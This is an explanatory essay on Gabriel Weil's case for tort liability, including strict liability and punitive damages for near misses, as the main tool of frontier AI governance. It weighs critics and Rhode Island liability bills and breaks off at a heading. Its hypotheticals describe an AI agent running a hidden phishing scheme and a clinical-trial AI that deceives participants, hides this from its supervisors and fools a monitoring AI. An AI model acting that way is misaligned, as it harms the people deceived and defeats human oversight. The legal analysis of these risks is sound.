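# Gabriel Weil's case for tort law as the centerpiece of AI governance

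## The problem Weil wants liability to solve

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, argues that lawsuits for damages should be the main way to govern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Weil would have the law make companies pay for the harm their systems do and for the risk of catastrophe they took, and would rely less on telling companies how to build those systems. Most proposals for governing AI start with a legislature or an agency prescribing or approving conduct before any harm occurs.

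In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (May 2024), Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung gave tort law, under which injured people sue whoever injured them, an "important, albeit subsidiary" role. If they had to choose between tort law and regulation by an agency, they would probably choose regulation, but they thought lawsuits could fill the gap until it arrived and supplement it afterwards. Weil disagreed in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), the best-known statement of his case. Both pieces ran in Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security.

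Both sides want legislatures to amend tort law for AI, and both see some use for regulation. They still disagree over whether liability or regulation should be the main instrument. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), calls a robust regime of rules set in advance "urgently required". Weil's latest restatement of his case, *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (October 2026), proposes three changes to the law.

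The Lawfare essay draws on a much longer paper, which Weil first circulated in January 2024 as *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. The paper, now titled *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, is forthcoming in the Oregon Law Review in 2027. Weil taught at Touro University's law school in 2024 and is now listed in the University of Houston Law Center's faculty directory. Before AI, he worked mainly on environmental law. In Touro Law's *Faculty Spotlight Gabriel Weil*, he attributes his interest in AI to a broader interest in catastrophic risk and "internalizing externalities". His background in climate law influences the argument throughout.

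### What a tort suit is

A tort is a civil wrong other than a breach of contract. In an interview with Daniel Filan, *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil gave the examples of a car crash, a punch in the face and a keyed car. The victim can sue for money. The two parties need not have dealt with each other before, because everyone owes a duty of reasonable care to the people their activities foreseeably put at risk. In the United States, state judges make most of this law case by case, though legislatures can change it by statute. At trial, the judge decides questions of law and the jury decides questions of fact, which usually include the size of the award.

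Most claims for accidental injury require proof of negligence, meaning that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. A driver who hits a cyclist while reading a text message is negligent. But if the driver was sober, attentive and driving slowly, and the cyclist shot out from behind a van, the cyclist has no negligence claim, even if the injury is just as serious.

Strict liability makes someone liable for harm they cause even if they were careful. *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil's popular version of the argument, gives the example of a neighbor's pet tiger that bites off your hand. The neighbor owes you compensation however good the cage was. The same rule applies to blasting with dynamite.

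Compensatory damages cover the harm the plaintiff suffered, such as hospital bills, lost wages and pain. In theory, they leave the plaintiff indifferent between being injured and compensated, and never being injured at all. A jury might add punitive damages to punish or deter, for example if the defendant was racing drunk past a school. Under current law, punitive damages generally require malice or recklessness.

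All of this assumes that the defendant can pay. A driver with no insurance and no assets is judgment-proof. A court can award the cyclist a million dollars, but the cyclist will collect almost none of it, and the prospect of the award does little to make such drivers careful. Even a very rich company can be judgment-proof if the harm is large enough.

### The externality argument

Weil's case for applying tort law to AI rests on textbook economics. When OpenAI sells a product, the company and its customer share the gains, but some of the risk falls on third parties, such as the victims of a bioweapon that a terrorist group built with an AI system's help. Economists call such a cost an externality. Because the product's price doesn't include this cost, the seller has too little reason to spend money on reducing it, and the market produces too much of the risky product.

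The standard remedy is to make the producer pay for the harm, which is called internalizing the cost. A company that expects to pay for all the harm it causes will take any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. It will also delay a release when waiting is cheaper than the risk. Nobody has to tell the company which precautions to take. That matters to Weil because he doubts that anyone in government knows.

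Weil concludes from an example in the interview that a release can be a good bet for a company but a bad one for the world. Suppose the release has a 50 percent chance of earning the company $100 billion and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world. The expected gain is $50 billion. If the company is worth $1 trillion and counts only its own destruction, its expected loss is $1 million, which is negligible next to the gain. But if eight billion lives are valued at $10 million each, roughly the figure US agencies use for a statistical life, the expected loss is $80 billion, not counting future generations.

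The result on these numbers is closer than it seems, because the calculation leaves out what customers gain. If their expected gain were more than $30 billion, the bet would have a net expected benefit for people now alive. But a company facing that choice has no reason to do the calculation, and this part of the argument doesn't depend on the exact numbers.

Filan raised a different objection. The externality argument assumes that the people running AI companies know roughly how dangerous their systems are and lack only the incentive to act on it, but some of them may be wrong about the danger. A developer who sees no chance of catastrophe won't be deterred by any penalty for causing one. Weil called this a fair critique of liability on its own, and answered it with compulsory insurance, which would bring a more cautious party's estimate of the risk into the decision. His diagnosis is therefore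 incomplete by his own account, since bad incentives explain some of the excess risk but bad judgment may explain a good deal more. Damages act directly only on the incentives.

### Why a lawsuit and not a tax

A tax can make producers pay without going through the courts. Economists usually propose one equal to the external cost, called a Pigouvian tax, and Weil used to campaign for one on carbon. He doesn't want one for AI because he thinks AI differs from carbon in two ways, both of which favor lawsuits.

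Carbon emissions are easy to measure, and two people who each emit a ton of carbon dioxide at the same moment do the same damage. Economists disagree about the damage per ton, but once a government settles on a figure, it can multiply by the number of tons and charge each emitter that amount. However, nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular emitter. Everyone on Earth contributed, so a flood victim would more or less have to sue the whole world.

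Weil expects the reverse for AI, which has no equivalent of the ton to tax. Two models of the same size can pose very different dangers depending on what their developers did to make them safe. A tax on size would charge careful and reckless companies the same, discouraging AI in general without encouraging care. But when an AI system hurts someone, it will often be a specific system deployed by a specific company, so the victim will know whom to sue. Researchers use "alignment tax" to mean the extra cost of building a system that does what its makers intend. Weil wants liability to act as a "misalignment tax" that exceeds the alignment tax.

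Weil concedes that a tax would work well if someone could accurately measure a system's risk at release. But a regulator who could do that could simply decide whether to allow the release. A court ruling after an accident can at least use evidence from the accident.

The measurement half of this comparison is strong, but the tracing half is a forecast and less certain. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that if a criminal uses an AI system to steal someone's bank login, the victim may never learn that AI was involved, let alone which system. Several companies can also share responsibility, as when one trains a model, another adapts it and a third sells the result. Tort law can handle this through joint and several liability, which lets the victim collect the whole award from any one of the responsible companies. That company then recovers the others' shares. Some states instead limit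 each defendant's liability to its own share, which is worse for the victim if one of the companies can't pay.

Other harms cannot be usefully traced to their source. Weil gives the example of Meta releasing a model openly, Chinese laboratories learning from it, and OpenAI rushing out a dangerous system in response to the new competition. No court would hold Meta liable for what OpenAI's system then did. Harm from racing is much more like harm from carbon emissions than harm from a car crash, and Weil accepts that it may call for direct regulation.

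### Could contracts do the job?

The technology-policy writer Dean Ball would leave much more of this to private agreement. In *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)* (2025), Ball recounts that for most of American history contracts decided who paid when things went wrong, with tort law covering the remaining cases. In the mid-twentieth century, a group of judges and scholars changed that by applying strict liability to manufactured products, sometimes overriding signed contracts, in the hope that companies would compete on safety.

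Ball considers the result a disaster. Premiums for medical malpractice insurance rose 30 percent a year between the late 1970s and early 1980s, vaccine makers left the market, and towns removed the diving boards from their swimming pools. Ball says people who want AI companies to be liable make the same arguments today. This history is at best suggestive evidence against Weil, because the essay also says that the evidence on how many lives strict liability saved is mixed, and without that number nobody can say whether the benefits justified these losses.

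*How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* (2025) proposes an alternative. An AI company and its business customer would each have an AI system negotiate how to split the risk of each use. A florist automating routine paperwork would get generous cover from the AI company, while a hospital would get less. The contracts could include payments to injured third parties, and lawmakers could set minimum terms. In exchange, AI companies would get a shield against tort claims.

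This is a serious proposal for harm to the customers themselves, and Weil's argument loses little by conceding it, since an externality by definition falls on somebody else. The proposal is weaker when the harm falls on bystanders. One of Ball's own examples is an AI sales agent that defames a rival business, which has no contract with the agent's seller or buyer. The seller and buyer can divide the costs between themselves however they like, but neither has much reason to include a payment to the rival in their contract unless the rival could otherwise sue.

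A reader commenting on Ball's essay similarly argues that the terms a bystander would accept depend on who would be liable in tort if there were no contract. Leaving the loss with the victim is also a policy choice, and an inefficient one, because the developer, unlike the bystander, can invest in making the product safer.

Lawmakers could close the gap by requiring every contract to cover bystanders, but that protection would come mainly from the statute, not from the bargain between the AI company and its customer.

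American law has faced a similar problem before. According to a Lawfare history of products liability, nineteenth-century courts mostly limited claims over a defective product to people who had a contract with its seller. *MacPherson v. Buick* broke that rule early in the twentieth century by allowing people to sue manufacturers for negligence without having a contract with them.

Ball does not claim that contracts can handle catastrophes, such as an accidental pandemic from a drug company's AI-assisted research, and sets those cases aside. According to Ball, the evidence suggests that liability alone gives companies only a weak incentive to guard against extreme risks, because managers tend to ignore them. This neglect may be partly rational, since no company would ever have to pay the damages in full, a defect Weil also finds in the law. But Weil should worry that managers might ignore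 remote risks under any law, in which case better damages rules would not help much.

### Two gaps in present law

Tort law already applies to AI companies, but Weil argues that it doesn't make them pay for enough of the harm they cause. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (2024), his own summary of the long paper, identifies two gaps.

One obstacle for plaintiffs is the need to prove carelessness. A plaintiff who claims negligence has to identify a reasonable step that the company failed to take and that would have prevented the injury. Current law does not count declining to build or release the system as a reasonable step, so the plaintiff has to point to a known technique that would have made the system safe. For frontier systems, there may not be one. A company could follow every established practice, release a system that nobody knows how to make reliable, and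 owe nothing when it injures someone.

Van der Merwe and colleagues are more hopeful about existing law. In their example, a user tells a model to make money, and it does so by hacking into bank accounts. A developer that took no reasonable precautions against this could plausibly be liable today. But that liability depends on the developer having been careless. Weil proposes strict liability because he is worried about careful developers whose models still cause harm.

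The other gap is that the largest harms can never be paid for. Human extinction would leave no one to bring a lawsuit, and a lesser catastrophe could leave the courts unable to function or cost more than the company and its insurers have. Weil told Filan that insurance policies top out at around $10 billion, which would cover about a thousand deaths at $10 million a life.

Suppose a disaster has probability *p* and would do harm *H*, and a court could collect at most *A* from the company, insurance included. The expected harm to society is *p* × *H*, but the company expects to pay only *p* times the smaller of *H* and *A*. As long as *H* is no greater than *A*, the two amounts are equal, and compensatory damages give the company an incentive to take the full expected harm into account. Once *H* exceeds *A*, the company's expected payment stays at *p* × *A*, however much worse the disaster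 would be.

Suppose a release carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing a million people, and a court could collect at most $50 billion from the company. The harm would be $10 trillion, so the expected harm is $10 billion, but the company's expected bill is only $50 million, or 0.5% of the expected harm. A $100 million precaution that removed the risk would be worth a hundred times its price to society, but a company looking only at its legal exposure would reject it. Strict liability makes no difference here, because the bill is already as large as the company can pay.

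How much this gap in liability matters depends on how much of the expected harm from AI comes from disasters too large to compensate. Weil believes that, on plausible assumptions, most of it does. Someone who thinks such disasters are extremely unlikely will see a small gap in a system that mostly works. Van der Merwe and colleagues take the gap seriously and treat it as a reason to bring in regulation. Weil would instead have courts make defendants pay for the catastrophic risk earlier, in cases where the harm was still small enough to compensate.

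## Strict liability for harm done by AI systems

Weil proposes strict liability, which would make AI developers pay for harm their systems cause even when the developers were careful. This works mainly for harm that a company can afford to pay for. He proposes punitive damages to address harm beyond a company's ability to pay.

### What a negligence court leaves out

*The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) gives the example of an SUV driver who runs over a pedestrian. A court will ask whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but generally not whether the trip was worth the danger to other people or whether the driver should have bought a lighter car. In economists' terms, negligence law regulates the level of care (how carefully people do something) and mostly ignores the level of activity (how much they do it, or whether they do it at all).

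Weil expects an equally narrow inquiry for AI, with courts checking only whether the company used well-established safety methods.

Invented figures can illustrate the difference this makes. Suppose a company would earn $20 million from releasing an AI system whose expected harm to strangers is $50 million. Standard precautions would cost $5 million and reduce the expected harm to $40 million. Another $15 million of research would produce a new technique that reduces it to $10 million.

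Under negligence, the company pays for the standard precautions, because skipping them would invite lawsuits that cost more than $5 million. It then releases the system and keeps $15 million. It owes nothing for the $40 million of harm that remains, so it has no reason to do the research. Under strict liability it owes the full $40 million, so it gains by spending $15 million on research that avoids $30 million of harm. Even then, the precautions, the research and the remaining $10 million of harm add up to $30 million, which is more than the release earns, so the company holds the release back until it finds a cheaper way to reduce the harm.

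Weil emphasizes safety research. Regulators can make companies adopt existing methods, but they have few ways to make anyone invent better ones. Strict liability gives companies a financial reason to develop new methods, but the company that pays for an invention doesn't get its full value because competitors can copy it. Weil would use prizes and subsidies to make up the difference.

Ramakrishnan thinks Weil has the law wrong, because courts sometimes find that a defendant should not have engaged in an activity at all. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court said that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Judges tolerate a driver's scenic detour because everyone else tolerates it too, but no such custom protects the release of a system that might behave dangerously. Ramakrishnan also looked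 for cases in which an AI developer argued in its defense that nobody could have predicted or prevented its model's dangerous behavior, and found none. The developers argued instead that they had taken reasonable precautions.

The drug case is a good answer to the claim that negligence *cannot* cover a decision to release. The evidence from the lawsuits is weaker. When the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after talking to ChatGPT, sued OpenAI, the company answered that it had tested the model thoroughly and that the model had passed. This is roughly the defense Weil predicts, and if a jury accepts it, the family will lose their negligence claim. It's too early to know how often juries will accept it.

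Weil also worries that causation will be hard to prove. A plaintiff who shows that a developer skipped a round of testing must still prove that the testing would have prevented the injury, which is difficult when nobody can trace how the model produced the behavior. Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax this requirement when the carelessness is clear. In *Zuchowicz v. United States*, a federal appeals court upheld a finding of causation because the negligent act had raised the chance of the kind of accident that followed. This helps only plaintiffs who can show that the developer was careless.

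### Ways to get strict liability

Courts could extend to AI the strict liability rule for abnormally dangerous activities, which covers blasting. In his popular essay, Weil describes these activities as uncommon and as creating large risks even when done carefully. Renee Henson (2024), in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, argues that AI meets this description, partly because its makers admit they don't know what it can do. Weil accepts that applying the category to software would be a significant extension.

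The first legal obstacle is that courts have generally applied the rule to people who use dangerous things, not to those who sell them, such as gun dealers. The second is that the Third Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American tort law, excludes any activity in common use. As more companies build highly capable models, it gets harder to call building them uncommon, as Ramakrishnan points out, so the legal argument could weaken even as the danger grows.

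People often call products liability strict, but most states haven't settled whether it applies to software. A federal court in Florida ruled in 2025 that a Character.AI chatbot was a product. Even where products liability applies, its strictest rule covers manufacturing defects, such as a crack in a single bottle. A flaw in a model is usually present in every copy, which makes it a design defect. Many courts judge designs by weighing their risks against their benefits and the cost of making them safer, which is very close to asking whether the designer was careless. A plaintiff would again have to identify a precaution that the developer should have taken. Some states ask instead whether the product was as safe as consumers expect, which is a stricter test, but bystanders may have no expectations about the product.

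Products liability also applies only to things that a company sells or distributes. It would not cover a model stolen from a developer's servers, or one that escapes while the developer is using it internally.

A third possibility is vicarious liability, under which an employer pays for wrongs that an employee commits on the job. Several scholars would treat an AI system as the employee. Existing doctrine fits badly here too, because an AI agent that departs from its task to defraud a stranger has arguably acted outside the scope of its employment, and a developer no longer controls a model it has published for anyone to download. A legislature can avoid these problems by writing a new rule.

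### The Rhode Island bill

Weil helped design an AI liability bill that Senator Victoria Gu and Representative Lauren Carson sponsored in Rhode Island in 2025, as S 358 and H 5224. In the Rhode Island General Assembly's *Sen. Gu, Rep. Carson introduce bill to set liability standards for AI* (2025), Gu says the bill focuses narrowly on accidental harm that the user never intended.

Weil illustrates the bill with an example in which a user tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent concludes that the easiest way is to send phishing emails that trick people into handing over personal information, then steal their identities. It hides the scheme so well that a careful user would not notice. The user is innocent, and the victims may be unable to name a precaution that would have prevented the harm.

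The House text, the Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2025), makes the developer liable, however careful it was, if two conditions are met. First, the system must have caused the injury by conduct that would be negligence, an intentional tort or a crime if done by "an adult human of sound mind". Identity theft clearly qualifies. Second, neither the user nor any company that modified the system intended that conduct or could reasonably have anticipated it. If one of them did or could have, the ordinary law applies and the victims sue that party. Weil summarizes the rule as holding the developer responsible when everyone further down the chain is innocent.

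Many wrongs depend on what the wrongdoer was thinking. Fraud, for example, requires an intention to deceive, and a developer might argue that software has no intentions. The bill therefore has the jury imagine a human who did the same things in similar circumstances. If that person would have meant to deceive, the jury presumes that the system did. The developer can rebut the presumption with evidence, but not by arguing that AI systems can't have mental states.

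Developers have two defenses. One applies if the system met the standard of care for humans who do the same job. The other covers a "capabilities failure", where the system performed worse than its user expected but did nothing that would be wrongful in a person. An example is an agent that designs an ugly website and attracts no customers. Neither defense protects the developer of the phishing agent.

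So the bill makes the developer strictly liable, but only when the system falls short of a human standard of care, which is much narrower than the rule for dynamite. If an AI system drives as carefully as a good human driver and still hits a cyclist, the cyclist gets nothing from the developer, even if millions of copies are on the road. The SUV problem remains in that case. The bill also excludes deliberate misuse, including the example of a terrorist with a bioweapon that features heavily in the case for liability. It doesn't provide for punitive damages or require insurance.

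Comparing systems with humans will also get harder. Ramakrishnan imagines a diagnostic model that nearly every competent doctor uses. If the doctors' error rate sets the standard, the model can hardly fail to meet it, because doctors who rely on the model make the same errors. If a general-purpose assistant runs a house and accidentally burns it down, there may be no human job to compare its work with.

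The 2025 version applied only to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost above $100 million, and to large modifications of such models. It let only non-users sue and excluded defamation. Carson and three colleagues introduced a new version, H 8052, in February 2026. It covers every AI system and lets users sue. It also drops a phrase limiting claims to injuries that meet the "actual harm element" of negligence. A developer might have used that phrase to avoid paying for purely financial losses, including those in Weil's phishing example.

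But the new text, the Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2026), also takes something away from victims. In 2025 both defenses applied only to the new strict liability. In 2026 they became "absolute" defenses that also defeat claims under the common law and existing statutes. Consider an example from Ramakrishnan in which a malicious user tricks a model into giving instructions for a chemical weapon by claiming to be working on defenses against it. The model may have been as careful as a reasonable person, while its developer carelessly failed to monitor the user's requests. Today the victims could sue the developer for negligence. Under H 8052, the model's good behavior would apparently protect the careless developer. It's hard to see why a supporter of liability would want this. (The defenses also still refer to a "covered model", a term the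 2026 bill no longer defines, so the drafting may just be careless.)

None of the bills passed. A House committee recommended holding HB 5224 for further study in February 2025 (FastDemocracy, *HB 5224*, 2025), and a Senate committee recommended the same for SB 358 in March (FastDemocracy, *SB 358*, 2025). *What Rhode Island lawmakers did — and didn't do — on AI* (Castro, 2026) lists the House bill among the year's failures. Rhode Island did pass narrower laws on companion chatbots and on AI in mental health care.

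Legislators and campaigners elsewhere have tried related ideas:

- New York's A08833 closely follows the 2025 Rhode Island text, and BillTrack50's *NY A08833* (2025) shows it going to the Assembly's science and technology committee in January 2026.
- The federal AI LEAD Act, a 2025 Senate bill that Ramakrishnan still lists as a proposal in 2026, would let people sue AI developers under rules based on products liability.
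- The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) is a model bill from a nonprofit, published in July for legislatures to adopt. It would make frontier developers strictly liable only for catastrophes, such as 100 deaths or $1 billion of property damage.

Unlike Rhode Island's bill, the Future of Life Institute's covers misuse. But its threshold doesn't suit Weil's approach well, because he most wants liability to apply to dangerous systems while the harm they do is still small.

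### Would it stop useful things?

A company that pays for all the harm its AI systems do, but collects only part of the benefit, will develop too little AI. Van der Merwe and colleagues worried that strict liability would hinder innovation, and Ramakrishnan makes this the main argument against it.

To see the problem, suppose the release in the earlier example would also bring $50 million of benefits to people who pay the company nothing. Under negligence, the company releases the system with standard precautions, and society gains $25 million after subtracting the harm. Strict liability makes the company hold the release back, so society gains nothing. If the government adds a $50 million subsidy, the company does the research and releases a safer system, and society gains $40 million.

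Weil intends the third outcome. He would reward the benefits through grants, tax credits and prizes, and he notes that Congress already spends billions on these. Letting companies off the cost of injuries is a badly targeted subsidy, because it gives the most to those who do the most harm. But his policy needs the rewards as well as strict liability, because on these numbers strict liability alone is worse than current law.

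Ramakrishnan doubts that the subsidy would work even if Congress paid for it. A developer must decide how readily its model will answer questions about safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine. If the developer must pay whenever somebody uses the answer to hurt themselves, it will train the model to refuse too often. A large grant for AI development wouldn't change that, because the company keeps the grant whether or not the model answers. Only a subsidy for answering particular questions would help. Ramakrishnan thinks that legislatures are unlikely to create one and that running it would take a great deal of expertise.

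This is a strong objection to making developers pay for every harm in which their models play a part, but a much weaker one to the Rhode Island bill. It would not be wrongful for a pharmacist to give accurate information about doses to someone who shows no sign of distress, or to suggest a plausible diagnosis that turns out to be mistaken, and the bill holds models to the same standard. This human standard of care weakens the bill's incentives, but it also protects most of the useful behavior that Ramakrishnan fears losing.

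### Improving negligence instead

Ramakrishnan would instead reform negligence law. The reforms are substantial because current law has a gap that even Weil's description of the phishing case understates. Negligence law generally imposes no duty to protect strangers from purely financial loss. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), accountants carelessly prepared an audit, a lender relied on it and lost money, and New York's highest court rejected the lender's negligence claim. A developer whose agent defrauds people is in the same legal position as those accountants, so the victims could lose even if they proved that the developer had been careless.

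Ramakrishnan would have courts recognize a duty to take care not to release agents that engage in conduct that would be fraud or another intentional tort or crime if a human did it. He would also add a "malfunction doctrine" to make negligence easier to prove. Once the plaintiff shows that the model behaved in a clearly flawed way, the jury could find the developer negligent without further evidence of carelessness. In a stronger version, the developer would have to prove that it had been careful.

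One of his suggested tests for a malfunction is whether the behavior would be a crime or an intentional tort if a human did it, which is nearly the Rhode Island test. The two proposals would often produce the same verdict. But if a developer persuaded the jury that it took reasonable care, Weil would still hold it liable and Ramakrishnan would not.

Ramakrishnan has a further reason for letting it go, which concerns harm too large to pay for. A developer that will go bankrupt after any disaster has little reason, under strict liability, to make the disaster smaller. Under negligence, better precautions might let it escape liability altogether. His example has a developer with $5 billion in assets, a possible catastrophe costing $200 billion, and three safety programs that it could adopt. Working out the expected costs gives the following, in millions of dollars:

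| Program | Price | Remaining risk | Developer's total cost under strict liability | Society's total cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Basic | 10 | 1% | 60 | 2,010 |
| Advanced | 50 | 0.5% | 75 | 1,050 |
| Comprehensive | 200 | 0.1% | 205 | 400 |

Strict liability leads the developer to choose the basic program. If a negligence court treats the advanced program as reasonable care, the developer adopts that one instead, because spending $50 million on it removes all liability. Ramakrishnan is right that negligence does better here, but only marginally. Neither rule leads the developer to adopt the comprehensive program, which is by far the best for society. If the court required it, the developer would instead buy the basic program for $10 million and accept a 1% chance of losing $5 billion. Both rules are constrained by the limit on what the developer can lose.

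Weil has the stronger case for smaller harms, because the developer can pay for them and the prospect of bankruptcy doesn't distort its choices. Ramakrishnan says he is open to a narrow form of strict liability for egregious malfunctions, so the two don't disagree very much about ordinary accidents.

### Fifty sets of state rules

In 2025, Kevin Frazier, a fellow in AI and law at the University of Texas, objected to state-by-state liability rules while defending a proposed ten-year federal moratorium on many state AI laws. According to Weil, Frazier feared that companies would have to deal with dozens of different liability rules, which would hurt small developers most, and that state governments and judges lacked the expertise to enforce them consistently.

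Weil replied that the basic elements of negligence are already much the same in every state, and that strict liability doesn't prescribe procedures for companies to follow. A company would have to make its system safe and pay when the system hurts someone, but it wouldn't need separate testing procedures for Rhode Island and New York. Weil would accept a federal liability law, but he didn't trust Congress to pass one and thought a moratorium on state laws would leave nothing in their place.

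Weil is right that differences in liability are easier for developers to handle than conflicting rules about how to build a model, but he overstates the point when he says that strict liability avoids the patchwork problem "entirely". Rhode Island's bill changed between its 2025 and 2026 versions on which systems it covered, who could sue and how its defenses affected existing claims. If several states had passed different versions, a developer could have sold the same model everywhere, but it would have needed a lawyer in each state to work out what it owed.

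## Punitive damages for catastrophes that did not happen

Even if every state adopted strict liability, a developer would have no reason to worry about catastrophic harm beyond what it could pay for. Weil wants courts to charge for that risk while the company can still pay and the courts still function. They would do this in near-miss cases, where a system does harm small enough to pay for, but in a way that suggests it could have caused a catastrophe. The victims would collect compensation for their injuries plus punitive damages equal to the expected cost of the catastrophe, which is its probability multiplied by the harm it would have done.

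### The clinical trial

Weil's main example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial of a risky new drug. When it has trouble recruiting participants honestly, it deceives or coerces people into taking part instead of telling its human supervisors. It also fools a second, more trusted AI system that is supposed to monitor it. The drug makes the participants very ill, and they sue.

Weil argues that the company got lucky. Perhaps the system had narrow goals, or understood too little about its situation to attempt anything more ambitious. But the company couldn't have been confident of that before release. It presumably thought the system wouldn't behave like this at all.

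Suppose 100 participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, so compensatory damages come to $10 million. The jury also finds that using the system this way carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe too large to pay for, with average harm of $1 trillion. The expected harm is therefore $2 billion. Dividing it equally gives each participant $20 million in punitive damages, 200 times their compensation.

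The threshold for "too large to pay for" isn't settled. Weil told Filan that his paper set it at $1 trillion, far above the $10 billion or so that insurance policies now cover. He would start with a low threshold and raise it for any company that proved it could buy more coverage. A company with a $100 billion policy would owe ordinary compensation for harms up to that amount, and punitive damages for the risk of anything larger.

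### The formula

Weil (2024), in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, gives a formula for the punitive damages *S* that one plaintiff receives:

*S* = *N* × (*CP* / *CT*) × (*EP* / *EA*)

- *N* is the expected harm from catastrophes too large to pay for, judged at the time the company trained or deployed the system.
- *CP* is the plaintiff's own compensatory damages.
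- *CT* is the total harm of the payable kind.
- *EP* is the elasticity of the catastrophic risk with respect to the plaintiff's injury. If precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the catastrophic risk, *EP* is 1. If they reduce the catastrophic risk by only 10 percent, it is 0.2.
- *EA* is the average of this elasticity across all the payable harms.

In the clinical trial, *N* is $2 billion, *CP* is $100,000 and *CT* is $10 million. All the injuries happened in the same way, so *EP* equals *EA*. The award is $2 billion × 1/100 × 1, or $20 million.

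Now suppose that only half the participants were victims of the deception and have an elasticity of 1, while the other half were injured by an ordinary dosing error and have an elasticity of 0.2. The average is 0.6. Each deceived participant gets about $33.3 million and each of the others about $6.7 million, but the total is still $2 billion. The elasticities determine how the plaintiffs share *N* but don't affect its size.

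In a reply to a reader of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil wrote that punitive damages would be available only to the extent that the best precautions against the small harm would also reduce the catastrophic risk. The formula doesn't ensure this. If dosing errors had injured all 100 participants, and preventing such errors barely reduced the catastrophic risk, *EP* and *EA* would be equally small and would cancel out. The company would owe the full $2 billion for injuries almost unrelated to the catastrophe. Courts would need a separate rule, such as a minimum elasticity, to prevent this.

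### If the near miss was unlikely

Weil's example begins after the accident, so it omits the probability of the accident, which would matter a great deal to a company deciding whether to release the system. If that probability was 10 percent, the company's expected bill depends on the meaning of *CT*, which Weil describes in two ways. He defines it as the total *expected* payable harm, but later says that estimating it is a matter of how much harm the system "has actually done". The table extends his example to both meanings; the 10 percent and the results are not his.

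| Meaning of *CT* | Value of *CT* | Award per participant | Total award | Company's expected payment |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Harm actually done | $10 million | $20 million | $2 billion | $200 million |
| Harm expected in advance | $1 million | $200 million | $20 billion | $2 billion |

If courts base the award on the harm actually done, the company expects to pay only a tenth of the cost of the risk. Basing it on the harm expected in advance fixes this and fits Weil's aim of making companies expect to pay for all the harm they expect to cause. But the award is then $20 billion, twice what he says an insurance policy will cover, and a company that can't pay it is again judgment-proof.

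More generally, if a near miss has probability *q*, the award has to be *N* / *q*. A company that can pay at most *A* will face the full cost of the risk only if *N* / *q* is no more than *A*. If *q* is 10 percent and *A* is $50 billion, *N* can be at most $5 billion.

For Weil's release with a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world, *N* would be the $80 billion calculated earlier. A company worth $1 trillion could pay that if a near miss were almost certain to come first. If the chance of a near miss were 5 percent, the award would have to be $1.6 trillion, more than the company is worth. Weil acknowledged to Filan that a system with a 50 percent chance of ending the world would produce an award too big to collect. On these numbers, that can happen at far smaller risks too, though the scheme still works worst for the most dangerous systems.

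### Legal barriers

Current law allows punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, which plaintiffs could sometimes prove against an AI developer. Ramakrishnan thinks a developer would invite punitive damages if it defended releasing a dangerous model by saying it had no way to reduce the danger. But Weil needs punitive damages to be available against careful developers too, since they can still impose a large risk.

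The Constitution's guarantee of due process also limits the size of punitive awards. In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), the Supreme Court struck down a $2 million award to the buyer of a secretly repainted car, who had lost $4,000. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), it rejected an award of 145 times the compensatory damages and said that few awards above a single-digit ratio would be constitutional. Weil's clinical trial example has a ratio of 200, or 2,000 if *CT* is the harm expected in advance.

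*Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* concedes no precedent exists for basing punitive damages on risks that never materialized, which is slightly too pessimistic. In *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), the Supreme Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on $19,000 of actual damages, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost the victim millions if it had worked. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court barred juries from using punitive damages to punish a company for injuring people outside the lawsuit, and said the potential harm considered in its earlier cases was to the plaintiff. Nearly all of the $2 billion in Weil's example represents harm to people other than the plaintiff.

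Weil answers that punitive damages exist because compensation alone sometimes deters too little. In the 1990s, the legal economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell argued that punitive damages should make up for the chance that a wrongdoer escapes liability. If only one victim in four will sue, each one who does should collect four times the harm. Their argument doesn't require malice. Weil extends it to catastrophes, after which victims would have no chance of collecting in full. This is a significant extension, because Polinsky and Shavell were concerned with injured victims who didn't sue, whereas Weil would impose damages for injuries that nobody has suffered.

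Courts haven't followed Polinsky and Shavell, and Weil told Filan not to expect them to adopt his proposal either. He suspects many lawyers see punitive damages as a way to express disapproval, which makes little sense against a company that did nothing blameworthy. Courts also couldn't drop the malice requirement for AI alone, so they would have to drop it for every kind of defendant.

A legislature could make the change just for AI. Weil thinks a statute might also satisfy due process by giving companies fair warning. A statute would help with fair warning, but *Williams* also rests on a defendant's right to contest the claims of absent victims, and warning companies doesn't settle whether they could contest those claims in a trial about *N*. Passing the statute would also be politically hard. Weil admits that legislatures almost always limit liability when they reform tort law, although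 he thinks his proposal would look moderate next to a ban on training large models.

Another problem is how tort law values deaths. In almost every state, relatives can sue for their own losses when someone dies, but nobody can sue for what the life was worth to the person who died. A quick and painless extinction would leave no medical bills and no bereaved relatives, so a court that applied the existing rules literally would value it at zero. Weil doubts that any court would do that, but he thinks legislatures should change the rule.

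### Estimating the risk

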